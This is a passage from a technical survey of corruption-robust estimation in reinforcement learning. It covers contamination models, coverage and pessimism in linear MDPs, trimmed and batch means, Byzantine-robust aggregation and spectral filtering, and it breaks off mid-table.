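# Robust estimation from corrupted trajectories in reinforcement learning: trimmed maximum likelihood and robust means

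## Reinforcement learning data and what an ε-fraction of corruption means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from records of what earlier decisions led to. Some of those records may be false because a sensor failed, someone mistyped an entry, or someone who stands to gain from a bad decision rule altered part of the log on purpose. Robust estimation is a branch of statistics that seeks estimates that stay near the truth when a small fraction of the data is arbitrarily wrong. Reinforcement learning borrows tools from this field, including robust means, which average the data but limit the influence of extreme values; robust linear regression, which fits a linear formula without letting a few false records determine the result; and trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits a probability model while leaving out the records that fit the model worst. Each tool's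 guarantees depend on what counts as one record and what an adversary may do to it.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. In a clinic, the state might be a patient's condition, the action a treatment, and the reward some measure of recovery. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function r(s, a) gives the average reward. Both depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means.

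An episode runs for H steps, where H is the horizon. Each recorded step (s, a, r, s′) is a transition tuple, and the tuples of one episode, in order, form a trajectory. Some papers instead use an infinite process in which a discount factor γ < 1 shrinks later rewards, and 1/(1−γ) roughly replaces H.

A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value is the total reward it can expect from step h onwards:

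V_h^π(s) = E[ r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H | s_h = s, π ].

The action value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation ties one step to the next:

Q_h^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}^π(s′).

This recursion makes corruption more harmful than in an ordinary regression. A method that estimates Q at step h uses its own estimates from step h+1, so a false record late in the episode can distort the value estimates for earlier steps. A false next state can do damage even if the reward is correct. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing a very low-value s′ with a very high-value one can change the estimated future return by almost H.

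The learner knows neither P nor r. An estimate of P fitted to data is a transition model, and an estimate of r is a reward model. Some methods fit both and then compute a good policy inside the fitted MDP, while others estimate Q or improve the policy directly. Either way, the measure of success is the suboptimality gap, the value of a comparison policy π̃ minus the value of the learned policy π at the start of the episode:

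SubOpt(π, π̃) = V_1^π̃(s_1) − V_1^π(s_1).

The comparison policy is usually the optimal one. For example, suppose there is one state, H = 1, and two actions, A and B, with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A policy that always chooses B has a gap of 0.1, and one that chooses A or B with equal probability has a gap of 0.05.

In online learning, the learner's own actions determine what data it collects. In offline learning, it works from a fixed dataset produced by someone else's policy. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and driving as natural offline cases, since doctors and drivers leave plenty of records and experiments could be fatal. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists dependence on outside data among the reasons why offline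 learners are easy to poison. An offline learner also cannot check a suspicious record by trying the action again, as an online learner can.

### Huber and strong contamination

The numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean and median of 5. If an adversary replaces the 7 with 1,007, the mean jumps to 205 but the median stays at 5. With a different replacement, the adversary could move the mean to any value. A single replacement can move the median by at most 1. For example, replacing the 3 with a large number leaves 4, 5, 6, 7 and the large number, which have a median of 6. To move the median without limit, the adversary must control three of the five values.

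The example also illustrates how the two standard models of ε-contamination differ. In Huber's 1964 model, each sample comes from the true distribution D with probability 1−ε and from a bad distribution Q with probability ε, so the learner sees draws from the mixture (1−ε)D + εQ. The adversary chooses Q but does not see the clean sample. In the strong model, the adversary first inspects all N clean samples and then replaces any εN of them. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that a Huber adversary can only add bad points, while a strong one can also delete the good points that matter most. Only the strong adversary can choose the 3 for being the lowest value and overwrite it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an oblivious adversary in between, who can coordinate the bad points with one another but must commit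 to them before seeing the data.

Under Huber's model, the number of bad samples is random. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it averages 10 and will sometimes be 15. This variation makes little difference in large samples. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that a strong adversary with a budget only slightly above ε can imitate Huber contamination except with negligible probability, so a guarantee against the strong adversary also holds under Huber's model. The paper also points out that when an adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which samples to corrupt, the samples the learner receives are no longer independent, so proofs that rely on independence must be modified.

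Some reinforcement learning papers use Huber's name but define a stronger adversary than his. Zhang and colleagues place their offline setting in the tradition of "Huber's contamination model", but their formal definition lets the adversary inspect the tuples and replace any εN of them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) and *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) also refer to "Huber" but define the strong adversary. The name also doesn't specify which parts of a record the adversary may change. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies environments that change in response to the policy in use, allows corruption of rewards and next states but not of states and actions, mainly to keep the analysis simple. In regression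 terms, the state and action are the covariates (inputs), and the reward and next state are the label (output). Some robust methods tolerate only corrupted labels, so whether a theorem applies can depend on which parts of the record the adversary may change.

### One per cent of what?

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 trajectories with horizon H = 100, for a total of 100,000 transition tuples. An adversary who rewrites 1% of the trajectories changes 10 of them, or 1,000 tuples, and leaves the other 990 trajectories clean. If the adversary can instead rewrite 1% of the tuples, it still changes 1,000 tuples but can spread them one per trajectory, leaving no trajectory clean. In general, corrupting an ε-fraction of the tuples can affect a fraction εH of the trajectories, and all of them once ε reaches 1/H.

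So the tuple-level adversary is more powerful. If all trajectories have equal length and the tampering happens after collection, a method that is robust to ε-corruption of tuples is also robust to ε-corruption of trajectories, because corrupting an ε-fraction of trajectories is one way to corrupt an ε-fraction of tuples. The converse is false. A method that scores whole trajectories and discards the worst 1% has no clean trajectories to keep when every trajectory contains one false step.

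The main papers differ in what ε is a fraction of. In their offline paper, Zhang and colleagues count tuples and assume that the clean ones are independent draws from one distribution ν over states and actions, which successive steps of a real trajectory are not. In the paper on two-player games, Nika and colleagues have an experimenter collect whole trajectories, but the adversary may corrupt an ε-fraction of the tuples inside them. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) count trajectories in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*. For online learning, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) count episodes in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. Their adversary watches the learner act and may replace the reward and next state at any step, but in at most an ε-fraction of episodes. In preference data, one sample is a pair of trajectories with a label saying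 which one a person preferred. Mandal and colleagues let the adversary change any part of εN such samples, so flipping one label counts as much toward the limit as entirely rewriting both trajectories.

Methods that run a separate regression at each time step are also vulnerable to corruption concentrated in one step. The tuples from step 1 of all the trajectories form a slice of 1,000, as do those from each later step. A tuple-level adversary with 1,000 changes could make all of them in step 1. The dataset would be 1% corrupt and the other 99 slices would be clean, but the regression for the first step would have no true data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, rule this out in a footnote by assuming that the data of each time step are ε-corrupted. This adds almost no restriction in their setting, because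 their samples are whole pairs of trajectories and each bad sample puts at most one bad entry in each slice. It is a real restriction on the adversary when corruption is counted in tuples and the transition probabilities differ from step to step. The offline paper by Zhang and colleagues can avoid the problem without this assumption because its P and r are the same at every step. Any tuple can then be used for any step, and a random split into H groups leaves each group with a corrupted fraction near ε.

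Counting corrupted data is even harder if the adversary interferes during collection. If the adversary changes the next state at step 10, the episode continues from there, so steps 11 to 100 follow the environment's true dynamics but may pass through states that the clean run might never have visited. Liu and colleagues therefore count trajectories when the tampering happens during collection and transitions when it happens afterwards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of the changes instead of counting altered tuples. For each recorded step, it takes the absolute difference between the reward plus expected next value under the true MDP and the same quantity under the corrupted one. The sum of these differences over all steps and trajectories is ζ, so a thousand changes of size 0.001 add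 as much to ζ as one change of size 1. To compare its bounds with results stated in ε, the paper divides ζ by the total number of recorded steps.

### Linear MDPs, coverage and pessimism

With many states no dataset can visit each one often enough to estimate P and r entry by entry. Most of the theory therefore assumes a linear MDP. There is a known map φ from each state and action to d features, and unknown parameters θ and μ, such that

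r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′).

Every policy's action value is then linear in the same features, Q_h^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw_h, so estimating values is a regression with d unknowns per step. A plain table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. In the two-action example, d = 2, φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1) and θ = (0.6, 0.5).

A regression can only learn about directions that the data contain. The feature covariance matrix Σ_ν = E_ν[φφᵀ] records how much of each direction the data distribution ν supplies, and uniform coverage demands that its smallest eigenvalue be at least ξ:

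λ_min(Σ_ν) ≥ ξ > 0.

If 90% of the records show action A and 10% show B, then Σ_ν has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ξ = 0.1. Theorists usually scale the features to length at most 1. The eigenvalues then sum to at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With 100 features, ξ is at most 0.01 even with ideal data. Tran and colleagues require this coverage separately at each time step.

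Uniform coverage is a lot to ask of a hospital's records, which will hardly contain the treatments that no doctor would choose. The relative condition number κ asks only whether the data contain what the comparison policy does. Write Σ̃ for the feature covariance that π̃ would produce:

κ = sup_w (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣ_νw), with 0/0 counted as 0.

In a table, κ is the largest ratio of how often π̃ visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For the two-action data, κ is 1/0.9, about 1.1, against the policy "always A" and 1/0.1 = 10 against "always B". If the records contained no B, ξ would be 0 and κ against "always B" would be infinite, but κ against "always A" would be 1, its best possible value, so the learner might still do as well as "always A".

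For that hope to come true the learner must not fall for an action about which it knows little. Pessimism is the standard precaution. The learner subtracts a penalty Γ from each estimated value before it compares actions:

Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a), with Γ_h(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)).

Here ŵ_h is the fitted weight vector, Λ is roughly the empirical covariance with a small constant added to its diagonal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the tabular case, the square root is close to one over the square root of the action's share of the data. Suppose the two-action log holds 1,000 records with rewards of 0 or 1, and an adversary with ε = 2% changes 20 of B's zeros to ones. This corrupts a fifth of B's 100 records and raises B's average from 0.5 to 0.7. Without a penalty, the learner picks B and loses 0.1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.11 for A and 0.32 for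 B, the adjusted values are 0.49 and 0.38, and the learner picks A. If B's 0.7 had been genuine, the same penalty would have made the learner lose 0.1 by picking A.

### Sampling error and corruption error

Some of the uncertainty about B in the two-action log is due to chance, because the log is small. An average over 100 rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard error of about 0.05. With 1,000,000 records instead of 1,000, B has 100,000 of them and the standard error falls to 0.0016. But an adversary who can change two per cent of the records can now change 20,000, which still moves B's average by 0.2. The learner cannot detect this from the log, because an uncorrupted log would look the same if B's true mean reward were 0.7. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that, in the online case, for any algorithm there is an MDP on which, with probability at least 1/4, it falls short of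 the optimum by at least ε/(2(1−γ)), however much data it gathers.

Error bounds in this field accordingly tend to have two terms,

error ≤ c/√N + g(ε),

where the first is sampling error and the second is what Kamath calls the cost of contamination. For the median of Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, the bound is of order 1/√N + ε. The reason for the ε is easy to see with unlimited data: an adversary who moves 1% of the points from the lower half to the far right makes the old 51st percentile into the new median, and in a Gaussian that lies 0.025 standard deviations from the centre. For the ordinary mean no finite g exists at all.

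Mandal and colleagues say that most of their results have this two-term form. Like much of the literature, they assume N is large enough for the ε-term to dominate. For the median with ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the terms are equal at N = 10,000, and extra records beyond that point reduce the error little. Coverage affects both terms. The shift of 0.2 in B's average is ε divided by B's share of the data (0.02/0.1), which in this example is ε/ξ. The standard error of B's average also grows as that share shrinks, but a larger log can offset this increase.

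## Estimating reward and transition tables with means and trimmed means

In a finite MDP with S states and A actions, a learner can estimate the reward and transition functions separately for each state-action pair, using the tuples that start with that pair. The average reward of these tuples estimates r(s, a), and the shares that end in each next state estimate P(· | s, a), one row of the transition table. These shares are also averages, because each next state can be written as a "one-hot" vector, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for the third of five states, and averaging these vectors gives the share of tuples that end in each state. The learner has d = SA reward means and d vector means to estimate, so robust means are the obvious tool to try.

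### The trimmed mean and its error

A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,007 leaves 4, 5 and 6, whose mean is 5. Lugosi and Mendelson, in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), analyse a variant that clips extreme values instead of discarding them. It splits the sample in half and uses one half to find a low and a high cut-off, at quantiles that depend on ε. It then moves every value in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half.

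The adversary can still place false values just inside the cut-offs. If these lie at a distance t from the true mean, an ε-fraction of false values shifts the average by roughly εt. The error therefore depends on how far out the clean data reach. Sub-Gaussian noise has tails that fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian, so t is of order σ√log(1/ε), where σ measures the spread. If the noise is only known to have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality allows t to be as large as σ/√ε. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL with Both Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Data Corruption*, assume even less. They require E|X − μ|^q ≤ σ^q for some q with 1 < q ≤ 2, where μ is the mean of X, so the variance may be infinite. Markov's inequality then allows t = σε^(−1/q). Ignoring constants, this gives:

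| Assumption on the clean rewards | Corruption error | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.02σ |
| Finite variance (q = 2) | σ√ε | 0.10σ |
| Finite moment of order q = 1.5 | σε^(1/3) | 0.22σ |
| Finite moment of order q | σε^(1−1/q) | |

The full bound of Chen and colleagues also has a sampling term. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ C₁σε^(1−1/q) + C₂σ(log(8/δ)/N)^(1−1/q),

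where C₁ and C₂ depend only on q. At q = 1.5, the sampling error shrinks like N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

They also prove that no estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. The ε-term is unavoidable because an adversary can make two rewards with different means produce the same data. For example, one reward could always be 0, while another equals σε^(−1/q) with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its mean is σε^(1−1/q). The adversary can make their data identical by changing the second reward's nonzero values to 0.

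### Concentrating the corruption on one pair

In these bounds, ε is the corrupted fraction of the samples used to compute a single mean. In a reward table, that fraction can be much larger than the corrupted fraction of the whole dataset, as with action B in the two-action log. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 tuples, 5,000 for each of 20 state-action pairs, and an adversary may corrupt 1% of them, or 1,000 tuples. If it spreads the corruption evenly, each pair has 50 corrupted tuples, and its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at most 0.01. If it corrupts 1,000 tuples from a single pair, 20% of that pair's data are corrupted and its average can move by up to 0.2.

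That 20% is the pair's effective contamination. If a pair makes up a share ν(s, a) of the data, the adversary can raise its effective contamination to

ρ(s, a) = min(1, ε/ν(s, a)).

With d state-action pairs, the rarest has at most a 1/d share of the data, so its effective contamination can reach at least dε, or 1 if dε is larger than 1. With ε = 0.01 and 100 pairs, the adversary can replace all the data for one pair.

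Zhang and colleagues use this attack in their offline paper to prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. With the same numbers, their construction has five states, four actions and H = 100, and the states form a tree in which the learner can reach state 4 or state 5 in two moves. In an MDP called M, one action in state 4 keeps the learner there and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. All other rewards are zero. The MDP M′ is identical except that an action in state 5 also keeps the learner in place and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2.

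Clean data from M′ contain about 1,000 ones among the 5,000 records of the action in state 5. The adversary can change 1,000 records, which is enough about half the time to turn all of those ones into zeros. The dataset then looks exactly like clean data from M. A learner that goes to state 4 on seeing this dataset is optimal in M but loses 0.1 reward per step in M′, while one that goes to state 5 loses 0.1 per step in M. Even a learner that randomizes must lose at least 0.05 per step in one of the two MDPs, or 4.9 over the remaining 98 steps.

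For general d and ε, the payment probabilities become dε/2 and dε. The rarest pair has at most N/d records, so it yields about εN ones at most, which is what the adversary can afford to erase. The actions in question must loop back so that the learner can collect the reward repeatedly, but at least half the pairs in the tree do this, so choosing the rarest of those costs at most a factor of two. For any algorithm there is therefore an MDP and an attack for which, with probability at least 1/4,

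SubOpt = Ω(dHε),

meaning that the loss is at least a constant times dHε. This remains true if the adversary changes only rewards, and if it knows only the data distribution ν and not the actual dataset. Letting the learner choose ν in advance doesn't help either, because even a perfectly balanced dataset gives each pair only a 1/d share.

Some robust estimators of a single high-dimensional mean, such as the spectral filter of the next section, have corruption error that does not grow with dimension. Zhang and colleagues explain the factor d here as a multi-task effect. Estimating a reward table involves d separate problems whose samples arrive in one dataset, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on any one of them.

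But the budget is still shared. An adversary that moves one entry by 0.2 has nothing left for the other 19. However it divides its changes, the shifts in the average rewards satisfy

Σ ν(s, a) · |shift(s, a)| ≤ ε.

The estimated reward of a policy that visits the pairs in the same proportions as the data would therefore shift by at most 0.01 per step. For a comparison policy with relative condition number κ, the limit is κε. But the learner does not know which entry is false, so a pessimistic penalty must be 0.2 on all 20 pairs to be safe, even though the adversary can corrupt only one of them by that much. This penalty lowers the estimated reward by 0.2 per step even for a policy with κ = 1, and in general by up to dκε. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on d can be avoided in easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy. The inequality above suggests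 that it can for false rewards in a table when κ is small, although κ can be as large as d for a policy that keeps returning to one pair.

### Zeros, ones and next states

Trimming works because some false values are too extreme to be plausible, but when every reward is 0 or 1, a false 1 looks the same as a true one. Suppose a state-action pair's 5,000 clean records contain 2,500 zeros and 2,500 ones, and the adversary changes 1,000 zeros to ones. The plain mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the learner discards the lowest 20% and the highest 20%, it keeps 500 zeros and 2,500 ones and gets 0.83, which is worse. Clipping at the 20th and 80th percentiles changes nothing, because those percentiles are 0 and 1. Trimming can distort the estimate even when the data is clean. If a pair's reward is 1 on 10% of visits and 0 otherwise, discarding the top 20% removes every 1, and the estimate becomes 0.

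No other estimator can fix this. Suppose the learner knows that up to 20% of a pair's records are false and sees an average of 0.6. The true mean could be 0.4 if an adversary changed zeros to ones, or 0.8 if the adversary changed ones to zeros. Any estimate must be off by at least 0.2 in one of these cases. Apart from sampling error, the plain mean is never off by more than 0.2, so no estimator can have a smaller worst-case error.

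For next states, the usual measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Changing one record out of n moves a share of 1/n from one next state to another, so an effective contamination of ρ moves the observed frequencies by at most ρ in total variation. Here too, no learner can guarantee an error below ρ. If two possible transition rows are 2ρ apart, the row halfway between them is ρ from both, so the adversary can make data from either one look like data from the halfway row. Any row the learner reports is then at least ρ from one of the two.

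Trimming each coordinate of the one-hot vectors can produce a row that isn't a probability distribution. If five next states are equally likely, each coordinate is 1 in 20% of the records and 0 in the rest. Discarding the top 20% of each coordinate leaves only zeros, so the estimated row sums to 0, whereas plain frequencies always sum to 1. With five next states and 5,000 records, the sampling error of plain frequencies is of order √(5/5,000), or about 0.03, while the concentrated attack can add 0.2.

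### From table entries to values

Errors in the reward table and the transition table have different effects on the estimated value of a policy. An error of ρ in a reward changes the value by ρ each time the policy uses that entry. An error of ρ in a transition row changes the expected value of the next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values at step h + 1 range from 0 to H − h, so this change can be as large as ρ(H − h). If every entry is off by at most ρ, adding the errors over all steps gives

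|V̂_1^π(s) − V_1^π(s)| ≤ Σ_{h=1}^{H} ρ(1 + H − h) = ρH(H + 1)/2.

For ρ = 0.01 and H = 10, the bound is 0.55, of which false rewards account for 0.10 and false transitions for 0.45.

Corrupted transitions do cause more error than corrupted rewards. Suppose an action keeps the learner in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the value over ten steps is 10. If the adversary changes 1% of the action's recorded rewards to 0, the estimated value falls to 9.9. If it instead changes 1% of the recorded next states to a dead end with no reward, the estimated chance of still being in the good state shrinks at every step, and the estimated value falls to 9.56.

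When the learner uses the estimated values to choose its actions, the loss can be twice as large, because it may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it picks. Zhang and colleagues use the standard result that the loss of value iteration is at most 2H times the largest error in a single Bellman update. Since that error can be ρH, the loss is at most 2ρH². With ρ = 0.2 and H = 10, the bound is 40, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 10. Their lower bound of order dHε uses only false rewards and grows linearly in H. They list the mismatch in H between their upper and lower bounds as an open problem.

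### Treating trajectories as batches

So far the learner has pooled all tuples that start with the same pair, but it could also use the fact that some tuples come from the same trajectory. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study how much such information can help. In their model, each honest source sends a batch of k independent draws from the same discrete distribution. The other sources, an ε-fraction of the total, may send arbitrary data chosen after seeing the honest batches. The best achievable error is of order ε/√k, compared with ε for individual samples.

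The improvement is possible because an honest batch has a predictable average. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is usually within 0.1 of one half, so a batch with 90 heads stands out. To pass as honest, the average of a false batch of k samples can differ from the truth by only about 1/√k. If a fraction ε of the batches are false in this way, they shift the overall estimate by about ε/√k.

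Some error remains however many batches the learner collects. Qiao and Valiant show this with two coins whose heads probabilities are (1 ± ε/√(2k))/2, where k is the number of tosses per batch and ε is the fraction of batches an adversary controls. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.49965 and 0.50035. The distributions of 100 tosses of the two coins differ by at most 0.01 in total variation, so an adversary who controls 1% of the batches can choose them so that the data from both coins have the same distribution.

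Their first algorithm counts how many samples in each batch fall inside each subset of the possible outcomes. For each subset, it finds the success probability whose binomial distribution best fits these counts, allowing for small differences between honest sources. It then combines the estimates with a linear program. A transition row with five next states has 32 subsets, which is manageable, but a row with 100 has more than 10³⁰. The guarantee also requires ε < 1/900. Later work, including *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), looked for faster methods. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), an estimator by Jain and Orlitsky needs on the order of S/ε² batches for S outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. For S = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 50,000 batches.

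Treating each trajectory as a batch helps mainly by limiting the concentration attack. Suppose the 100,000 tuples come from 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and each trajectory visits each of the 20 pairs about five times. An adversary who controls ten trajectories can fill all 1,000 of their steps with false records of one pair. In a pooled average, these make up about 17% of that pair's data. If the learner gives no trajectory more weight than five records, the false trajectories have only about 1% of the weight. Averaging within batches then reduces the error by at most a further factor of √5, or about 2.2.

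This protection depends on how many trajectories reach the pair. If only 40 honest trajectories do, ten false ones again make up 20% of the total. The protection also fails against an adversary who can change single tuples in any trajectory, because there may then be no honest batches. If the transition probabilities differ from step to step, each trajectory contains at most one record of a given pair at a given step, so k = 1 and averaging within batches does not help.

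Trajectories also violate the assumption of k independent draws, because what happens on one visit affects whether there is another. Suppose a treatment cures a patient with probability 0.5, and doctors repeat it until it works. With a long enough horizon, every trajectory is zero or more failures followed by one success. The success rate within a trajectory is 1 divided by the number of attempts, and its average over trajectories is about 0.69. Pooling all the attempts gives the correct 0.5, because patients who needed more attempts then count for more. Limiting the weight of long trajectories stops the adversary but brings back some of the bias.

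Batches are more useful when each source supplies many trajectories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider m agents who send data to a central server. An ε-fraction of them are "Byzantine", which means that they may send anything and may coordinate with each other. For each pair, the server runs an estimator called COW:

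1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean from each agent's data alone.
2. It finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
3. It caps every agent's sample size at the (2εm + 1)-th largest.
4. It averages the means of the agents in the group, weighted by the capped sample sizes.

Suppose 19 honest hospitals each have 250 records of a treatment with a true success rate of 0.5, and a twentieth hospital falsely reports 100,000 records with a success rate of 0.54. Pooling all the records would give an estimate of about 0.538. Under COW, the false hospital's interval probably overlaps with the honest ones, so it stays in the group. But the cap reduces it to 250 records, so it moves the average by only 0.002. If it had reported 0.9, COW would have dropped it because its interval would have been far from the others.

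When all m agents have n samples each, the error is of order

(σ/√n)(1/√m + ε√log m),

so both terms shrink as each agent collects more data. When batch sizes differ, the data that the cap removes are lost. Chen and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable: even if a few honest agents had infinitely many samples, the error could not go to zero, because the server cannot tell these agents from false ones who claim the same.

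For offline learning, they use COW inside pessimistic value iteration. They do not estimate whole transition rows. For each tuple the algorithm computes r + V̂_{h+1}(s′), the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and COW averages these numbers. If each agent supplies K tuples per step and all agents cover the pairs equally, the loss against a comparison policy is at most of order

H·p₀ + H²√(κS)(1/√(mK) + ε/√K),

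up to logarithmic factors, for ε < 1/3. Here p₀ is the expected number of times per episode that the comparison policy reaches a pair for which at most 2εm honest agents have data. The corruption term ε/√K vanishes as K grows. This does not contradict the Ω(dHε) lower bound, whose adversary may change tuples from any source. More agents, by contrast, reduce only the sampling term. The proof also assumes that each honest agent's tuples are independent draws, so it avoids the problem of the repeated treatment by assumption.

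### When biased estimates still give the optimal policy

A learner can misestimate values and still make the right decisions. If two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner picks the better one as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.05. Chen and colleagues extend this observation to whole MDPs in their 2024 paper on heavy-tailed rewards. They run pessimistic value iteration with trimmed means for the rewards and plain means for the transitions, and subtract a penalty that covers the possible error in both estimates.

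Their condition depends on the action gap Δ, the smallest positive value of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) among states that an optimal policy may visit, where V* and Q* are the values under optimal play. It is the cost of the least harmful mistake. If the penalty is at most b for every pair that an optimal policy uses, pessimistic value iteration loses at most 2Hb. The same reasoning applies to each decision separately: in any state on an optimal path, the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most 2Hb. If 2Hb < Δ, this shortfall is smaller than the smallest possible mistake, so it must be zero. With enough data, the learned policy is therefore exactly optimal with high probability if

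2H(C₁σε^(1−1/q) + εH) < Δ.

The first term comes from the trimmed means of the rewards and the second from the plain means of the next states. (The paper's abstract has εH where the theorem, once multiplied out, has εH².)

One could also compare the total loss with the policy gap, which is the loss of the best suboptimal policy. This would be a much stricter requirement. If a state occurs in one episode out of 1,000 and a mistake there reduces the return by 0.1, the action gap can be 0.1 but the policy gap is at most 0.0001.

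Exact recovery is compatible with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a different MDP for each ε. The rewards in that MDP differ by only about dε/2, so the adversary can always hide the difference. The recovery theorem keeps the MDP fixed, so a small enough ε can't change which action looks best.

ε must be very small because the constant C₁ is at least 128. With H = 10, σ = 0.5, q = 2 and an action gap of Δ = 0.1, the reward term alone requires ε to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. For rewards between 0 and 1, plain means do better, since their corruption error is at most ε. The condition is then 2H(ε + εH) < Δ, which allows ε up to about 0.00045. Given their large constant, trimmed means are worth using only when rewards can take extreme values.

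The theorem also rules out the concentration attack, because Chen and colleagues let the adversary change at most an ε-fraction of the rewards and next states of each state-action pair at each step. If the adversary instead has a single budget for all pairs at a step, the learner can replace ε in each pair's penalty with that pair's effective contamination, ε/ν(s, a). The argument still works, but the condition is harder to meet. If the rarest pair on an optimal path makes up 1/20 of the data, the transition term alone requires 2H²·20ε < Δ. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that allows fewer than 2.5 false tuples in every 100,000.

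## Policy gradient with outlier filtering in high dimensions

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters directly, without fitting a reward table or a transition table. It repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that seems to raise the return fastest. To estimate that direction, the learner combines many episodes into one vector, which can have thousands of entries. Using a median or a trimmed mean for each entry limits the error in that entry, but the small errors add up to a large one across a long vector.

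### Small errors in many coordinates

Suppose the clean points come from a Gaussian distribution in d = 10,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary replaces a fraction ε = 0.01 of them with points that have a large positive value in every coordinate. Each coordinate's median moves by only about 0.013, but the error of the whole vector is 0.013 × √10,000, or about 1.3. In general, the coordinatewise median errs by about ε√d, and the coordinatewise trimmed mean by about ε√d × √log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by ε√d.

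Discarding points far from the centre doesn't help. A clean point deviates by about 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, so it typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. The adversary can put its false points at distance 100 too, all in the same direction. Their distance doesn't distinguish them from clean points, and together they move the plain mean by 1.

These false points do stand out when the data are projected onto the right direction. Clean points then rarely lie more than 4 from the true mean, while the false ones lie 100 away. Tukey's median uses all directions and has an error of only about ε, but computing it is NP-hard in general. The spectral filter uses only the direction in which the data vary most, which standard linear algebra finds quickly.

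### The spectral filter

False points cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance. Suppose they make up an ε-fraction of the data and move the mean by m along some direction v. They must then lie m/ε from the true mean along v on average. Since the average of squares is at least the square of the average, they add at least

ε(m/ε)² = m²/ε

to the variance along v. With m = 1 and ε = 0.01 that is 100, compared with a clean variance of 1. False points scattered in random directions inflate no single variance much, but they also largely cancel in the mean, so the filter can safely leave them in.

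One version of the filter that Diakonikolas and Kane describe runs as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction v of greatest variance. If the variance along v is close to what clean data would show, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, give each of the εN points farthest from the mean along v a score equal to its squared distance along v. All other points score zero.
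4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point at or above it, and go back to step 1.

In the example, the mean is 1 away from the truth and the false points are the 1% farthest out. Each scores 99² = 9,801, so any threshold removes all of them and no clean points. A subtler adversary would mix its points with the tails of the clean data, and then every threshold would remove some of both. The random threshold deals with this by making each point's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the variance is too high, the false points account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least as many false points as clean ones. Since there are at most εN false points, the filter is unlikely to remove more than a few times εN clean ones.

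The remaining error depends on how much extra variance the adversary can hide. For Gaussian data with variance 1, deleting the most extreme ε-fraction of points along a direction lowers the variance by about ε log(1/ε), which leaves room for false points to add the same amount unnoticed. Setting m²/ε = ε log(1/ε) gives m = ε√log(1/ε). If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, false points can add about σ², and m²/ε = σ² gives m = σ√ε. In the example, ignoring constants:

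| Estimator | Error | Value at d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
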